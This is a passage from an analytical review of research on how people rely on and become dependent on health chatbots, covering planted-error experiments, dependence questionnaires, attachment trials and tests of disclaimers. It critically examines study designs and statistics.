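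The forms also received unequal numbers of right and wrong answers, which affects the pooled figures. If each form had equal weight, the difference on clear questions would be about 31 points instead of 26.

The ASHAs liked the most misleading chatbot best. In pairwise comparisons, the chatbot with colleagues' stories won 53 of 61, and the Health Department one won 11. A developer who chose by user preference would have picked the chatbot whose errors the ASHAs almost always accepted.

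Wadhwa and colleagues think that the official tone made the ASHAs pause and compare the advice with their training. One ASHA said she noticed a mistake this way. But the wrong answers differed in content as well as tone. A false statement about the guidelines contradicts something an ASHA has learned, whereas a statement that a colleague stopped counselling a family could be true even if the colleague broke the rules. If this explains the result, the official form helped because the ASHAs knew the guidelines. Most patients don't know them, and an official-sounding error might persuade them more. The experiment did not test this, because no patients took part.

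The ASHAs may also have been reasonable to follow a colleague's example. Many turn to each other first because supervisors are far away and colleagues often know which advice families will accept. Wadhwa and colleagues consider this habit sensible but dangerous when a chatbot imitates a colleague without a colleague's accountability. They still count following the example as over-reliance because the advice was wrong. On the contested questions, though, whether the advice was wrong depends on the answer key. One ASHA explained that she sometimes cannot press a family that is aggressive about its choice, so an ASHA who would stop counselling may be judging her own village correctly.

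### Choosing between two chatbots

Good discrimination by users does not settle which chatbot is better. In this invented example, two chatbots each give 1,000 answers:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 950 | 850 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 150 |
| Share of right answers that users accept | 95% | 90% |
| Share of wrong answers that users accept | 90% | 20% |
| Right answers accepted | 902.5 | 765 |
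| Errors accepted | 45 | 30 |
| Difference between acceptance rates | 5 points | 70 points |
| d′ | 0.36 | 2.12 |

Chatbot A has the better accuracy score, while B's users are far better at spotting errors and accept 15 fewer of them. But A's users also accept 137.5 more right answers. The choice therefore turns on how much worse it is to accept an error than to lose a right answer. If it is k times as bad, B is better when

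15 × k > 137.5, so k > 9.2

At five times as bad, A comes out ahead by the equivalent of 62.5 right answers. At 20 times, B is ahead by 162.5.

Wadhwa and colleagues argue that over-reliance is the worse mistake. An ASHA who rejects a right answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and colleagues, but one who follows a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. This argument is convincing for people who have other good sources of help, but much weaker for a patient without a doctor, and it fails when the right answer is to call an ambulance. Someone who ignores that advice during a heart attack is in as much danger as someone who believes a false reassurance, so k is close to 1. A tester should therefore do the calculation separately for each kind of advice.

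The example also shows the value of helping users of an accurate chatbot to spot its errors. If A's users accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as B's, they would accept 855 right answers and 10 errors. That is 47.5 fewer right answers and 35 fewer errors than they accept now, which is worthwhile if accepting an error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

### What people do outside the laboratory

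Surveys can show what people say they did with real advice, but usually not whether the advice was right. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people in several countries in May 2024. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for health information in the past year, mostly ChatGPT, 48.4% had followed the advice and 19.4% had cross-checked it, so at least 29% had followed it without cross-checking.

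Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums and social media, although people's trust varied little between sources. Reliance may differ from trust here, and the lower rates may also reflect what people asked. Only 54% of the chatbot users had asked about conditions or symptoms, compared with 85% of those who used search engines, and some questions do not call for action. Because there were so few chatbot users, the true share who follow advice could be from about 36% to 61%.

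A more recent commercial poll, Uswitch's *Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), found that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion. That figure covers advice on health and on other subjects, such as money and careers.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, has better evidence from a randomised trial. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on 2,302 UK adults recruited in July 2025. Most had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their own health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice (73.0% for health), compared with 59.5% of the control group. Following personal advice is evidently common, though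 some participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The personal conversations brought no lasting gain in well-being over talking about hobbies.

More than 60% of participants followed even the advice with the highest stakes. Luettgau and colleagues see a possible miscalibration, because people did not become more cautious when more depended on the advice. But more caution would have helped only if the high-stakes advice was worse, and they found no sign that harmful advice was more common at higher stakes. They also filtered out harmful answers before participants saw them. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have received at least one. The trial therefore shows that people follow advice that is mostly acceptable, but it did not test whether they would reject bad advice.

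Planted-error experiments measure how people respond to bad advice, but they contain far more of it than a good chatbot gives. An error in every second answer may make participants more suspicious than ordinary users, who may stop looking for errors after seeing 50 good answers in a row. If so, the experiments underestimate how much people over-rely on chatbots in ordinary use.

### When patients cannot check the answer

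The ASHAs could compare the advice with their training, but a patient who asks whether a mole is harmless usually has nothing to compare the answer with. People in the UK trial were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which is often the advice they are least able to check against what they know.

Links to sources may not help users reject wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues showed physicians the sources that the AI cited and asked whether the sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases where they judged that no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where they judged that at least one did. Physicians already persuaded by the answer may have read the sources more generously, so the sources did not necessarily cause the difference. Still, judging a medical source would probably be even harder for patients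 than for physicians.

Experience can mislead patients too. A cold gets better with or without antibiotics, so wrong advice to take them will seem right to a patient who follows it.

Berger and colleagues' model shows what a person in this position can do. It assumes that the user and the AI make independent judgements, and that one of them is right whenever they disagree. If the user cannot tell right advice from wrong and accepts the same share of both, the model simplifies to

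final accuracy = own accuracy + share of advice accepted × (chatbot's accuracy − own accuracy)

Suppose a patient would be right about a certain kind of question 60% of the time, and the chatbot 90%. The patient's accuracy is 75% if they accept half of the advice that conflicts with their own view, and 90% if they accept all of it. If the chatbot were right only 40% of the time, the patient would do best to ignore it. So the best policy is to accept all of the chatbot's advice or none of it, depending on the kind of question. A patient who accepts all the advice of the chatbot that is right 90% of the time has an over-reliance rate of 100%, but no other policy open to them would be more accurate.

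For such a patient, appropriate reliance seems to mean choosing which questions to ask. This is related to what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust differs between a machine's functions. A patient might use a chatbot to explain a term in a blood test, but not to decide whether chest pain needs urgent care.

This has limits as advice to the public. Patients have to recognise what kind of question they are asking before they know the answer, and a man who thinks he has pulled a muscle may not realise that he is asking about his heart. Not asking also has a downside for people who cannot get an appointment. And the formula gives all mistakes equal weight, although some are worse than others.

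Alternatively, a patient could act on any advice to seek urgent care, but ask a nurse or doctor before following advice to stay at home if the symptoms could be serious. The patient would only have to judge which mistake would be worse, not whether the answer is right. This would lead to unnecessary visits, especially with models that recommend care too readily, and would be of little help to someone with nobody to ask.

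Researchers could test how people decide when to consult a chatbot and when to act on its answers. They could give participants a mixed list of health questions, ask which they would take to a chatbot and which to a doctor, and compare the choices with the chatbot's accuracy on each kind of question. They could then show participants the chatbot's answers, some of them wrong, and record which ones they would act on without asking anyone else.

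## Dependence on a health chatbot

Unlike reliance, which concerns a single answer, dependence takes weeks or months to develop. Researchers use "dependence" to mean at least four things, and a person can have one without the others.

| | Meaning | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Consulting the chatbot often | Usage logs, or a question about times per day |
| Learned dependency | Turning to AI by habit to solve problems, with less checking of one's own | "I rely too much on AI chatbots" |
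| Emotional dependence | Feeling that one needs the chatbot, and distress when separated from it | "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness" |
| Problematic use | Use that a person cannot control and that damages other parts of life | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" |

A person with diabetes who uses a chatbot every day to count carbohydrates may be only a frequent user. Someone who has stopped reading medicine leaflets because the chatbot has always supplied the dose shows learned dependency, even if they ask only once a month. A widower who feels abandoned when the chatbot goes offline is emotionally dependent. If he also talks to it until three every morning and cannot stop, his use is problematic.

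### What the questionnaires measure

The statement about emptiness comes from the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), which psychologists wrote to measure dependence on other people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses only the scale's five statements on craving, reworded to refer to a chatbot. People rate each statement from 1 to 5. Another is "I sincerely believe that I need the chatbot more than others need theirs".

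The statement about failing to cut down is one of 11 in the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS). Some describe clear harm, such as losing sleep or lying to family about how much one uses ChatGPT. Others may not indicate a problem. For example, people who use the therapy chatbot Wysa as intended would probably agree that they turn to it "to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety". Another statement is about feeling anxious when the chatbot is unavailable, so the PCUS partly measures emotional dependence.

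The Generative AI Dependency scale also combines several of these notions. Its 11 statements cover preoccupation with AI, negative consequences ("My use of generative AI has caused concerns for me") and withdrawal ("I feel unsettled or distracted when I cannot use generative AI"), according to *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026). None of these parts measures whether people still check answers for themselves.

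People who feel dependent on chatbots do not always score high on such scales. Between June and August 2025, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked 290 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 whether they felt dependent on chatbots, and 74 agreed. On average, however, these 74 disagreed with statements from the ADS-9, the PCUS and an AI dependence scale. Their median answer to whether they always needed chatbots to be available was 2.5 out of 5, compared with 1 for the other participants. The two groups did answer the statements somewhat differently, but counting only people with high scores would have missed many who felt dependent.

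Part of the mismatch probably comes from the word "dependent". Milton and colleagues' participants used it to describe habits such as asking AI first about everything, or handing over their schoolwork and decisions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so the participants' dependence was closer to learned dependency than to emotional dependency. Dependent participants used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not clearly differ between the groups.

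The scales can also overstate dependence. Milton and colleagues cite other psychologists' warning that measures modelled on substance addiction may make ordinary use look like a disorder.

Another weakness is that people have to imagine losing the chatbot to respond to most of the statements about distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) proposes a stricter test for bonds with robots, in which researchers record distress during an actual interruption. It also warns against inferring attachment from continued use of a device that a person needs for something else. Both points apply to health chatbots. For example, a patient's daily use may not reflect attachment if they open the chatbot only because it keeps their medication list.

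### Dependent readers and altered medical texts

If learned dependency means less checking, dependent people should be worse at noticing errors. *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested this. The first had 338 students at an American university, nearly all in business or economics, and the second had 563 online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

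The researchers had GPT-4o produce its own versions of five sets of hospital discharge instructions. Participants saw an original next to an AI version that was either correct or deliberately wrong about critical medical details. Unlike most patients, they could therefore find errors by comparing the texts. The wrong versions had errors in three places in the student experiment and six in the online one. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5.

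Participants had also completed a questionnaire about their dependency on AI. Ahmed and colleagues fitted a model in which the effect of accuracy on trust can vary with dependency:

effect of accuracy = a + c × dependency

Here, a is the effect for someone with a dependency score of zero, and c is the change in the effect for each additional point of dependency. The estimates were a = 2.107 and c = −0.399 for the students, and a = 0.203 and c = −0.459 for the online workers. c is negative in both groups, so more dependent people distinguished less between correct and wrong texts.

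The meaning of *a* depends on how the researchers scored dependency. If they centred the scores, by subtracting the average from each one, zero stands for an average participant. If they used the raw scores, zero stands for a hypothetical person who scored below the minimum of 1. Ahmed and colleagues write that they centred the scores in both experiments, but the students' results look as if they came from raw scores. The 95% interval for *a* runs from 1.337 to 2.878 for the students and from 0.115 to 0.290 for the online workers. The students' interval is almost nine times as wide, and the difference in sample size is far too small to explain that. Using raw scores could explain it, because an estimate for someone outside the scale would be imprecise.

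On that reading, the effects of accuracy are as follows:

| Dependency | Calculation | Extra trust in the correct text |
|---|---|---|
| Students, score of 2 | 2.107 − 0.399 × 2 | 1.31 points |
| Students, score of 4 | 2.107 − 0.399 × 4 | 0.51 points |
| Online workers, one point below average | 0.203 + 0.459 | 0.66 points |
| Online workers, average | 0.203 | 0.20 points |
| Online workers, one point above average | 0.203 − 0.459 | −0.26 points |

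Among the students, the difference in trust between the correct and wrong texts shrinks by more than half as the dependence score rises from 2 to 4. Among the online workers, the model predicts that highly dependent people trust the wrong text more than the correct one. People have no obvious reason to prefer the errors, so the straight-line model probably fits badly at high dependence scores. It is safer to conclude that the most dependent workers hardly distinguished the texts.

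Ahmed and colleagues call this weaker calibration, though strictly speaking it is weaker discrimination. Dependency may not be the cause, because the researchers measured it rather than randomly assigning it. People who know little about medicine may both use AI more and miss more errors. Careless answering could also produce the same pattern. The online workers received $0.50 each, and those who hurriedly agreed with every statement would have scored high on both dependency and trust, whichever text they saw. Only about 1% gave the same answer throughout a scale, but checking for identical answers would miss someone who alternated between "agree" and "strongly agree".

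The questionnaires are another reason for doubt. In the student experiment, the dependency and trust scales correlated so strongly (0.70) that they failed a standard test of whether they measure different things. That correlation is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which dependency barely predicts the students' trust when averaged across both kinds of text. The scales passed the test in the online experiment, so its results deserve more weight. But 11 of the 17 dependency statements in that experiment's questionnaire came from the Generative AI Dependency scale, which covers preoccupation and withdrawal, and two of the four trust statements were about AI tools in general.

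To test whether dependence itself impairs judgement, researchers could randomly assign people to use AI for all their health questions for some months or not to use it, and then compare how well the two groups judge the same texts.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether bold text would help. In half of the conditions, key passages of the AI version were in bold, including all six altered places in the online experiment. Bold text did not change trust overall (0.013 points among the online workers, interval −0.074 to 0.101). There was no clear sign that it helped dependent people notice errors, although the interval for this result does not rule out a modest effect. This is not very surprising, because bold type marks a passage as important without suggesting that it may be wrong.

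### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, ran a randomised trial to see how dependence develops. Participants in the United States used ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine conditions, which combined a type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or on any subject the participant liked).

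After the first week, emotional dependence averaged only 1.45 on the five-point scale. These are the main differences between the conditions at the end of the trial:

| Comparison | Emotional dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal subjects, compared with free choice | −0.06 | −0.03 |

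All six differences are statistically significant but very small, with the largest, 0.11 points, equal to about 0.15 standard deviations. Still, they go against the common expectation that a warmer voice or more intimate conversation will make people more dependent.

Fang and colleagues calculated these differences while holding daily use constant. People with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, compared with 4.35 for those with text. If a pleasant voice makes people talk longer, and talking longer makes them more dependent, this adjustment removes part of the voice's effect. A developer choosing between voice and text would also need the comparison without the adjustment.

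The results on time spent, which attracted more attention, are correlations. People whose daily use was one standard deviation longer scored 0.10 points higher on emotional dependence and 0.04 higher on problematic use. They were also lonelier and socialised less. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond the five-minute minimum, so long conversations may have made people dependent, or people who were already becoming attached may have talked longer.

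Participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely and with slightly less social contact, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Changes in emotional dependence are even harder to track, because they first measured it after a week of use and would have missed any earlier rise.

Dropout is another problem. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 counted as completing the study, because the researchers excluded anyone who missed three daily tasks in a row. The results therefore leave out people who quit because they disliked the chatbot or felt that using it was becoming a habit.

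### A few heavy users

A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), examined more than three million ordinary conversations. A language model labelled signs of emotion in them, such as seeking support or expressing affection, so no person had to read them. The researchers focused on heavy users of the voice mode. Among about 6,000 of them who mostly spoke English, most showed a given sign rarely or never, while a few showed it in more than half of their conversations.

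The trial had the same uneven pattern. Phang and colleagues sorted its participants into ten groups by total use, and the groups with the most use had clear increases in emotional dependence and declines in social contact. The average for all users could therefore stay low while a small group became very attached. Testers of health chatbots should report the share of users who score above a worrying level of dependence, as well as the mean score.

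The labels are a rough measure, and Phang and colleagues checked them against only a small set of examples. They partly match what users reported, since people who called ChatGPT a friend also showed more of these signs. But a person who seeks support after a cancer diagnosis would also trigger the labels, whether or not they depended on the chatbot.

OpenAI later estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). That would be 600,000 people even with the 400 million weekly users that Phang and colleagues give for early 2025.

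### An experiment that found no rise

Ho and colleagues found no increase in dependence in an experiment at a Singapore university between March and June 2025. For five days, 52 participants chatted with GPT-4o as if it were a friend, for at least five minutes a day. For another five days, they wrote a journal instead. Half chatted first and half journaled first. Dependence averaged 2.66 out of 5 after the chats and 2.61 after the journaling. The interval for the difference was −0.08 to 0.18 points, which rules out a large short-term effect.

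This is weak evidence about longer use. Five days may be too short for a habit to form, and there was no baseline measurement. The two-day break between conditions may also have been too short. If chatting had made people dependent and the effect lasted into the following week, those who chatted first would still have scored high after journaling, shrinking the difference between conditions. Participants did rate the technology's empathy higher after chatting (67.8 out of 100) than after journaling (51.6), so people can evidently come to see a chatbot as more understanding without reporting more dependence on it.

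### Warmer chatbots and growing attachment

A larger trial did find that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. The warmest versions joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned both the version and the subject of conversation, which was either UK politics or personal and emotional matters.

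Every week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. This separation distress was 6.0 points higher on a 100-point scale with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Reliance, which here included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice, was 2.7 points higher. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to them.

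People's enjoyment, by contrast, declined. Participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern psychologists associate with addiction. Excitement also fades in human relationships as attachment grows, but participants came to feel less understood by the AI too.

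The researchers then looked at each person's trends and found that 23.0% wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which they call signals of dependency formation. That is close to the 25% expected by chance if wanting and liking were each equally likely to rise or fall, independently of each other. The difference between the randomised groups is better evidence. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points. For warm versions combined with emotional conversations, it was one extra person for every 11, or about 9 points.

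Kirk and colleagues call these figures the "number needed to harm", but the pattern is not a diagnosis, and they did not find that the warm versions damaged people's health. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups had nearly the same emotional health (difference 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional subjects ended 0.06 standard deviations worse off than those who discussed politics. The researchers suggest that the emotional group may have missed a benefit, because the politics group did better than people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, while the emotional group did about the same as those people. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so this explanation is tentative.

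Emotional conversations also raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with conversations about politics. Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence after personal conversations, but the two studies measured different things. Acting on a chatbot's advice counts as reliance even if the person feels no craving for the chatbot. Talking about one's own problems naturally leads to more advice that one can act on than debating UK policy does.

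Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Of the 1,182 who answered the first survey, only 439 answered the second about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The study did not assign anyone to use the service, so the link may exist because people whose lives had become lonelier kept using it.

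None of these studies tested a chatbot built for therapy, a limit that Kirk and colleagues state. Trials that measured dependence on a therapy chatbot are hard to find. Such a trial would need to follow people after treatment ends, because a good therapist tries to help patients reach the point where they no longer need therapy.

### An anxious patient

A case report can show how several kinds of dependence combine in one person. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. In 2024, her boss recommended ChatGPT for emails to customers. Over the next two years, Hailey came to use it for about 90% of her professional emails, and also asked it what a boyfriend's message meant and whether a graduate school would accept her. She eventually told her therapist, "I'm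 worried I'm becoming dependent on ChatGPT."

Hailey used ChatGPT several times a day when life was uncertain but could go for days without it at other times, so frequency alone would have been a poor guide to her problem. She showed learned dependency, since she came to trust its judgement more than her own. She also kept asking it for predictions about her applications even though they upset her, which suggests some loss of control. But she kept her friends and had no major trouble at work, and she seemed to crave reassurance more than ChatGPT itself.

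Armstrong argues that ChatGPT may have fed the anxiety that led Hailey to use it. Reassurance brings brief relief, but it also keeps an anxious person from learning to tolerate doubt. Friends eventually tire of giving it, whereas ChatGPT was always available. The same could happen to someone who asks a chatbot about every headache. Even if every answer were medically correct and the chatbot scored perfectly on an accuracy benchmark, the person could become less and less able to let a symptom pass without asking about it.

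Armstrong is explaining one case and does not claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change. She used no standard questionnaire, and Hailey had sought reassurance from other people long before. Hailey concluded that she had lost confidence more than ability, but this is uncertain because no one tested her writing.

### A daily user who is better off

Consider a 61-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and no regular doctor. Every morning she tells a chatbot her blood sugar reading and what she plans to eat, and it helps her adjust her meals. Over a year, her HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over about three months, falls from 9.1% to 7.4%, and she would hate to lose the chatbot.

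She might rate the five ADS-9 statements on craving like this:

| Statement about the chatbot | Her rating |
|---|---|
| She feels an unbearable emptiness when it is distant | 1 |
| She could not bear to lose access | 3 |
| She needs it more than others need theirs | 5 |
| She always needs it to be available | 5 |
| She is emotionally dependent on it | 1 |

Her average is 3.0, about twice the average in Fang and colleagues' trial. But her two ratings of 5 are sensible judgements about her situation, because she needs a chatbot more than people with doctors do. Researchers have to look at the separate answers to distinguish a practical need from an emotional one.

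The problem may be common, because people who find AI useful tend to score higher on dependency. Liu and Liu (2026), in *perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*, found a moderate association (a standardised coefficient of 0.30) among 1,869 Chinese students in March 2026. Useful tools may make people dependent, or the questionnaires may partly count sensible use as dependence. A survey at one point in time cannot separate these explanations. Liu and Liu do distinguish dependency from heavy use and from wanting to keep using AI, defining it as persistent reliance that is hard to reduce and may have negative consequences.

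For this woman, the possible harms of using the chatbot matter most, such as lost sleep, less contact with her family or a delay in seeking care when she needs it. Her use should be compared with what she would do without the chatbot. If she would have had nobody to ask, the chatbot has not replaced a doctor. If a clinic opened nearby and she stayed away because the chatbot seemed sufficient, it would help her overall only if its benefits outweighed those of the care she missed.

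Loss of control would also change the verdict. A person who wants to stop using the chatbot but cannot is no longer using it for her own purposes, even if her blood sugar is excellent. This woman has never wanted to stop, so we don't know whether she could.

Losing a skill is harder to judge. She may no longer be able to plan a meal without help, but few people would say that relying on a calculator harms someone. The loss becomes dangerous if the chatbot is wrong or unavailable. Her blood sugar meter gives her some protection, since a bad breakfast suggestion will often show up in the next reading. If she stopped measuring because the chatbot told her she was doing well, she would lose that check, and her habit would fit the definition of learned dependency. She would also be in danger if she believed a nurse was watching her readings, which is a form of the therapeutic misconception.

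A user's dependence on a health chatbot puts her at risk because the company can raise the price, change the model or close the service. A researcher should record that risk separately from harm that has already happened. People with diabetes also depend on medicines whose supply can fail, and the usual response is to protect the supply and keep a reserve, rather than treat the dependence itself as harm. The comparison has limits, since an update could change the chatbot's advice without her noticing, whereas tablets have their dose printed on the box.

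Researchers would learn more from a planned interruption than from her questionnaire score. With her consent, they could switch the chatbot off for a week and give her a written plan and a nurse's phone number. If her readings stayed steady and she felt fine, the chatbot would be a convenience she could do without for a while. If her readings got worse but she stayed calm, her dependence would be practical, and a reliable replacement would address it. If she became distressed despite steady readings, that would suggest emotional dependence or anxiety like Hailey's. If she couldn't recognise the signs of low blood sugar without asking the chatbot, she would need to relearn them before the next real outage.

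## Whether warnings and explanations correct users' beliefs

A company that learns that some users think a nurse reads their messages will probably add a disclaimer. It assumes that people who know a chatbot's limits will have accurate beliefs about it and so make better decisions. That assumption contains several steps. Suppose the man with chest pressure uses a chatbot whose window carries the line "This is not a substitute for medical advice". For the line to help him:

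1. He has to notice it.
2. He has to understand it, for example that no doctor or nurse has checked the answer.
3. He has to believe that the answer he is reading could be wrong.
4. He has to act on that belief by seeking help if the answer is wrong, without rejecting it if it is right.

Research on product warnings uses a sequence that *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) summarises as noticing, comprehension and behavioural response. Belief needs its own step after comprehension because people can understand a warning and still think it is meant for somebody else. Researchers can test each step by asking people whether they saw the warning, what it means and how likely the chatbot's answer is to be wrong, then counting how many right and wrong answers they follow.

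### How often chatbots give disclaimers

Many chatbot answers no longer contain a disclaimer. Between February and April 2025, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to 17 language models. They counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a statement fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for models released in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the averages for 2023 and 2024 (12.4% and 7.5%) fit the decline. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo's disclaimers were oddly distributed, appearing in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 13.7% on emergencies and 0.3% on the safety of medicines.

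The newest figures cover only mental health. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, gave 41 models 19 vignettes, each written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Of the 35,055 answers, 11% contained a statement that the model was not qualified to give medical advice, while 85% recommended consulting a professional. The second figure may be too high, because the language model that did the counting found this recommendation in 85% of a sample of answers, while people who checked the same sample found it in 74%.

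These are the rates for some recent models when the patient asks:

| Model | Recommends a professional | States that it is not a doctor or not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |

A user can follow advice to see a psychiatrist without learning anything about the chatbot, and may still think that a nurse is reading the conversation. The figures exclude notices that an app displays outside the answer, because Flathers and colleagues sent their questions directly to the models.

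Health warnings can be hard to find. In February 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that Google's AI summaries showed no health warning at first. Users saw one only if they clicked "Show more", and then it appeared in smaller, lighter type below all the extra advice. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, bold type did not change participants' trust, so emphasis alone may not be enough.

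### One line against a set of cards

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of disclaimers for health chatbots, a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. A comparison group of 116 saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat window, as in ChatGPT and Gemini. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each with one risk, an example from a health conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with the reply. In one example, a user writes that they and their partner want to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband. This group had to spend at least five seconds on each card, rate its importance and say whether they already knew about the risk.

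The cards came in four versions. They covered either the general risks of language models or risks specific to health, but both used health examples. Half also included cards explaining why the risks arise, for example because a model generates text from probabilities and its sources are hard to trace.

All participants then clicked through the same five conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. The replies were unedited GPT-5.2 answers from early January 2026. Afterwards, participants used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate 11 statements about trusting AI for health information.

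Trust averaged 3.13 in the comparison group and 2.73 among those who read cards (d = −0.45, interval −0.66 to −0.24). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26). Explaining why the risks arise may have lowered it a little further (d = −0.21), but that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Zhou and colleagues had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to use AI for health information, but found no such increase. Confidence averaged 3.97 in the comparison group and 3.85 with the cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

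The effect also depended on the task. Participants rated how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot and using a search engine for five purposes, and the researchers subtracted one rating from the other.

| Purpose | Effect of the cards on preference for a chatbot over search (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| Living with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 |
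| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | −0.30 to 0.09 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to 0.14 |

Only the effects on medical questions and on living with a condition were significant in the researchers' main test. Companionship was the one purpose for which people preferred a chatbot to search, whether or not they had read the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a chatbot's immediacy and lack of judgement, and notice these more easily than the risks. But a search engine is also a poor source of company, so a comparison with a friend or a helpline might have given a different result.

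### Who learned from the cards

Before the experiment, participants answered two factual questions, one about what a language model is and one about how to treat information from it. In the comparison group, the people who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The effect of the cards rose by 0.31 points for trust and 0.42 points for confidence with each correct answer. If the overall differences between the groups apply to someone with the average score of 1.08, then approximately

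effect on trust = −0.40 + 0.31 × (score − 1.08)

effect on confidence = −0.12 + 0.42 × (score − 1.08)

By this estimate, people who got both questions wrong lost 0.73 points of trust and 0.57 points of confidence. People who got both right lost only 0.11 points of trust and gained 0.27 points of confidence. The cards therefore seem to have made people who understood the technology more confident about when to use it, and made those who didn't less confident and less trusting. That may be an improvement if the less informed people had been overconfident.

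Confidence also fell more among people who enjoy analytical thinking less. This result is weaker, because the researchers ran ten tests of this kind and only the link between knowledge and confidence would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. They also measured knowledge crudely, with only two questions.

Participants' comments show where the cards failed. Some people doubted that the examples applied to them, and one thought paying $20 a month for ChatGPT might explain why it gave better answers. Others formed new false beliefs. After reading an example about privacy, one participant thought an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. Many wrote that they would verify important information, but few said how.

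### Better judgement or plain discouragement

Zhou and colleagues say the cards correct miscalibrated trust, because less informed participants' trust moved closer to that of better informed participants. But participants never had to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the experiment cannot show that their trust became more accurate. No professional had validated the five GPT-5.2 answers, and if the answers were good, participants may have trusted them too little after reading the cards.

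The cards also showed only failures, so they would probably have lowered trust in any chatbot, however reliable. Because the comparison group read no cards, part of the effect may have come from spending several minutes thinking about danger rather than from the information on the cards.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that people see equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and that a warning reduces the share they follow from 60% to 44.5%:

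| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | All answers followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 80% | 40% | 60% | 1.09 |
| After it, if people are only discouraged | 65% | 24% | 44.5% | 1.09 |
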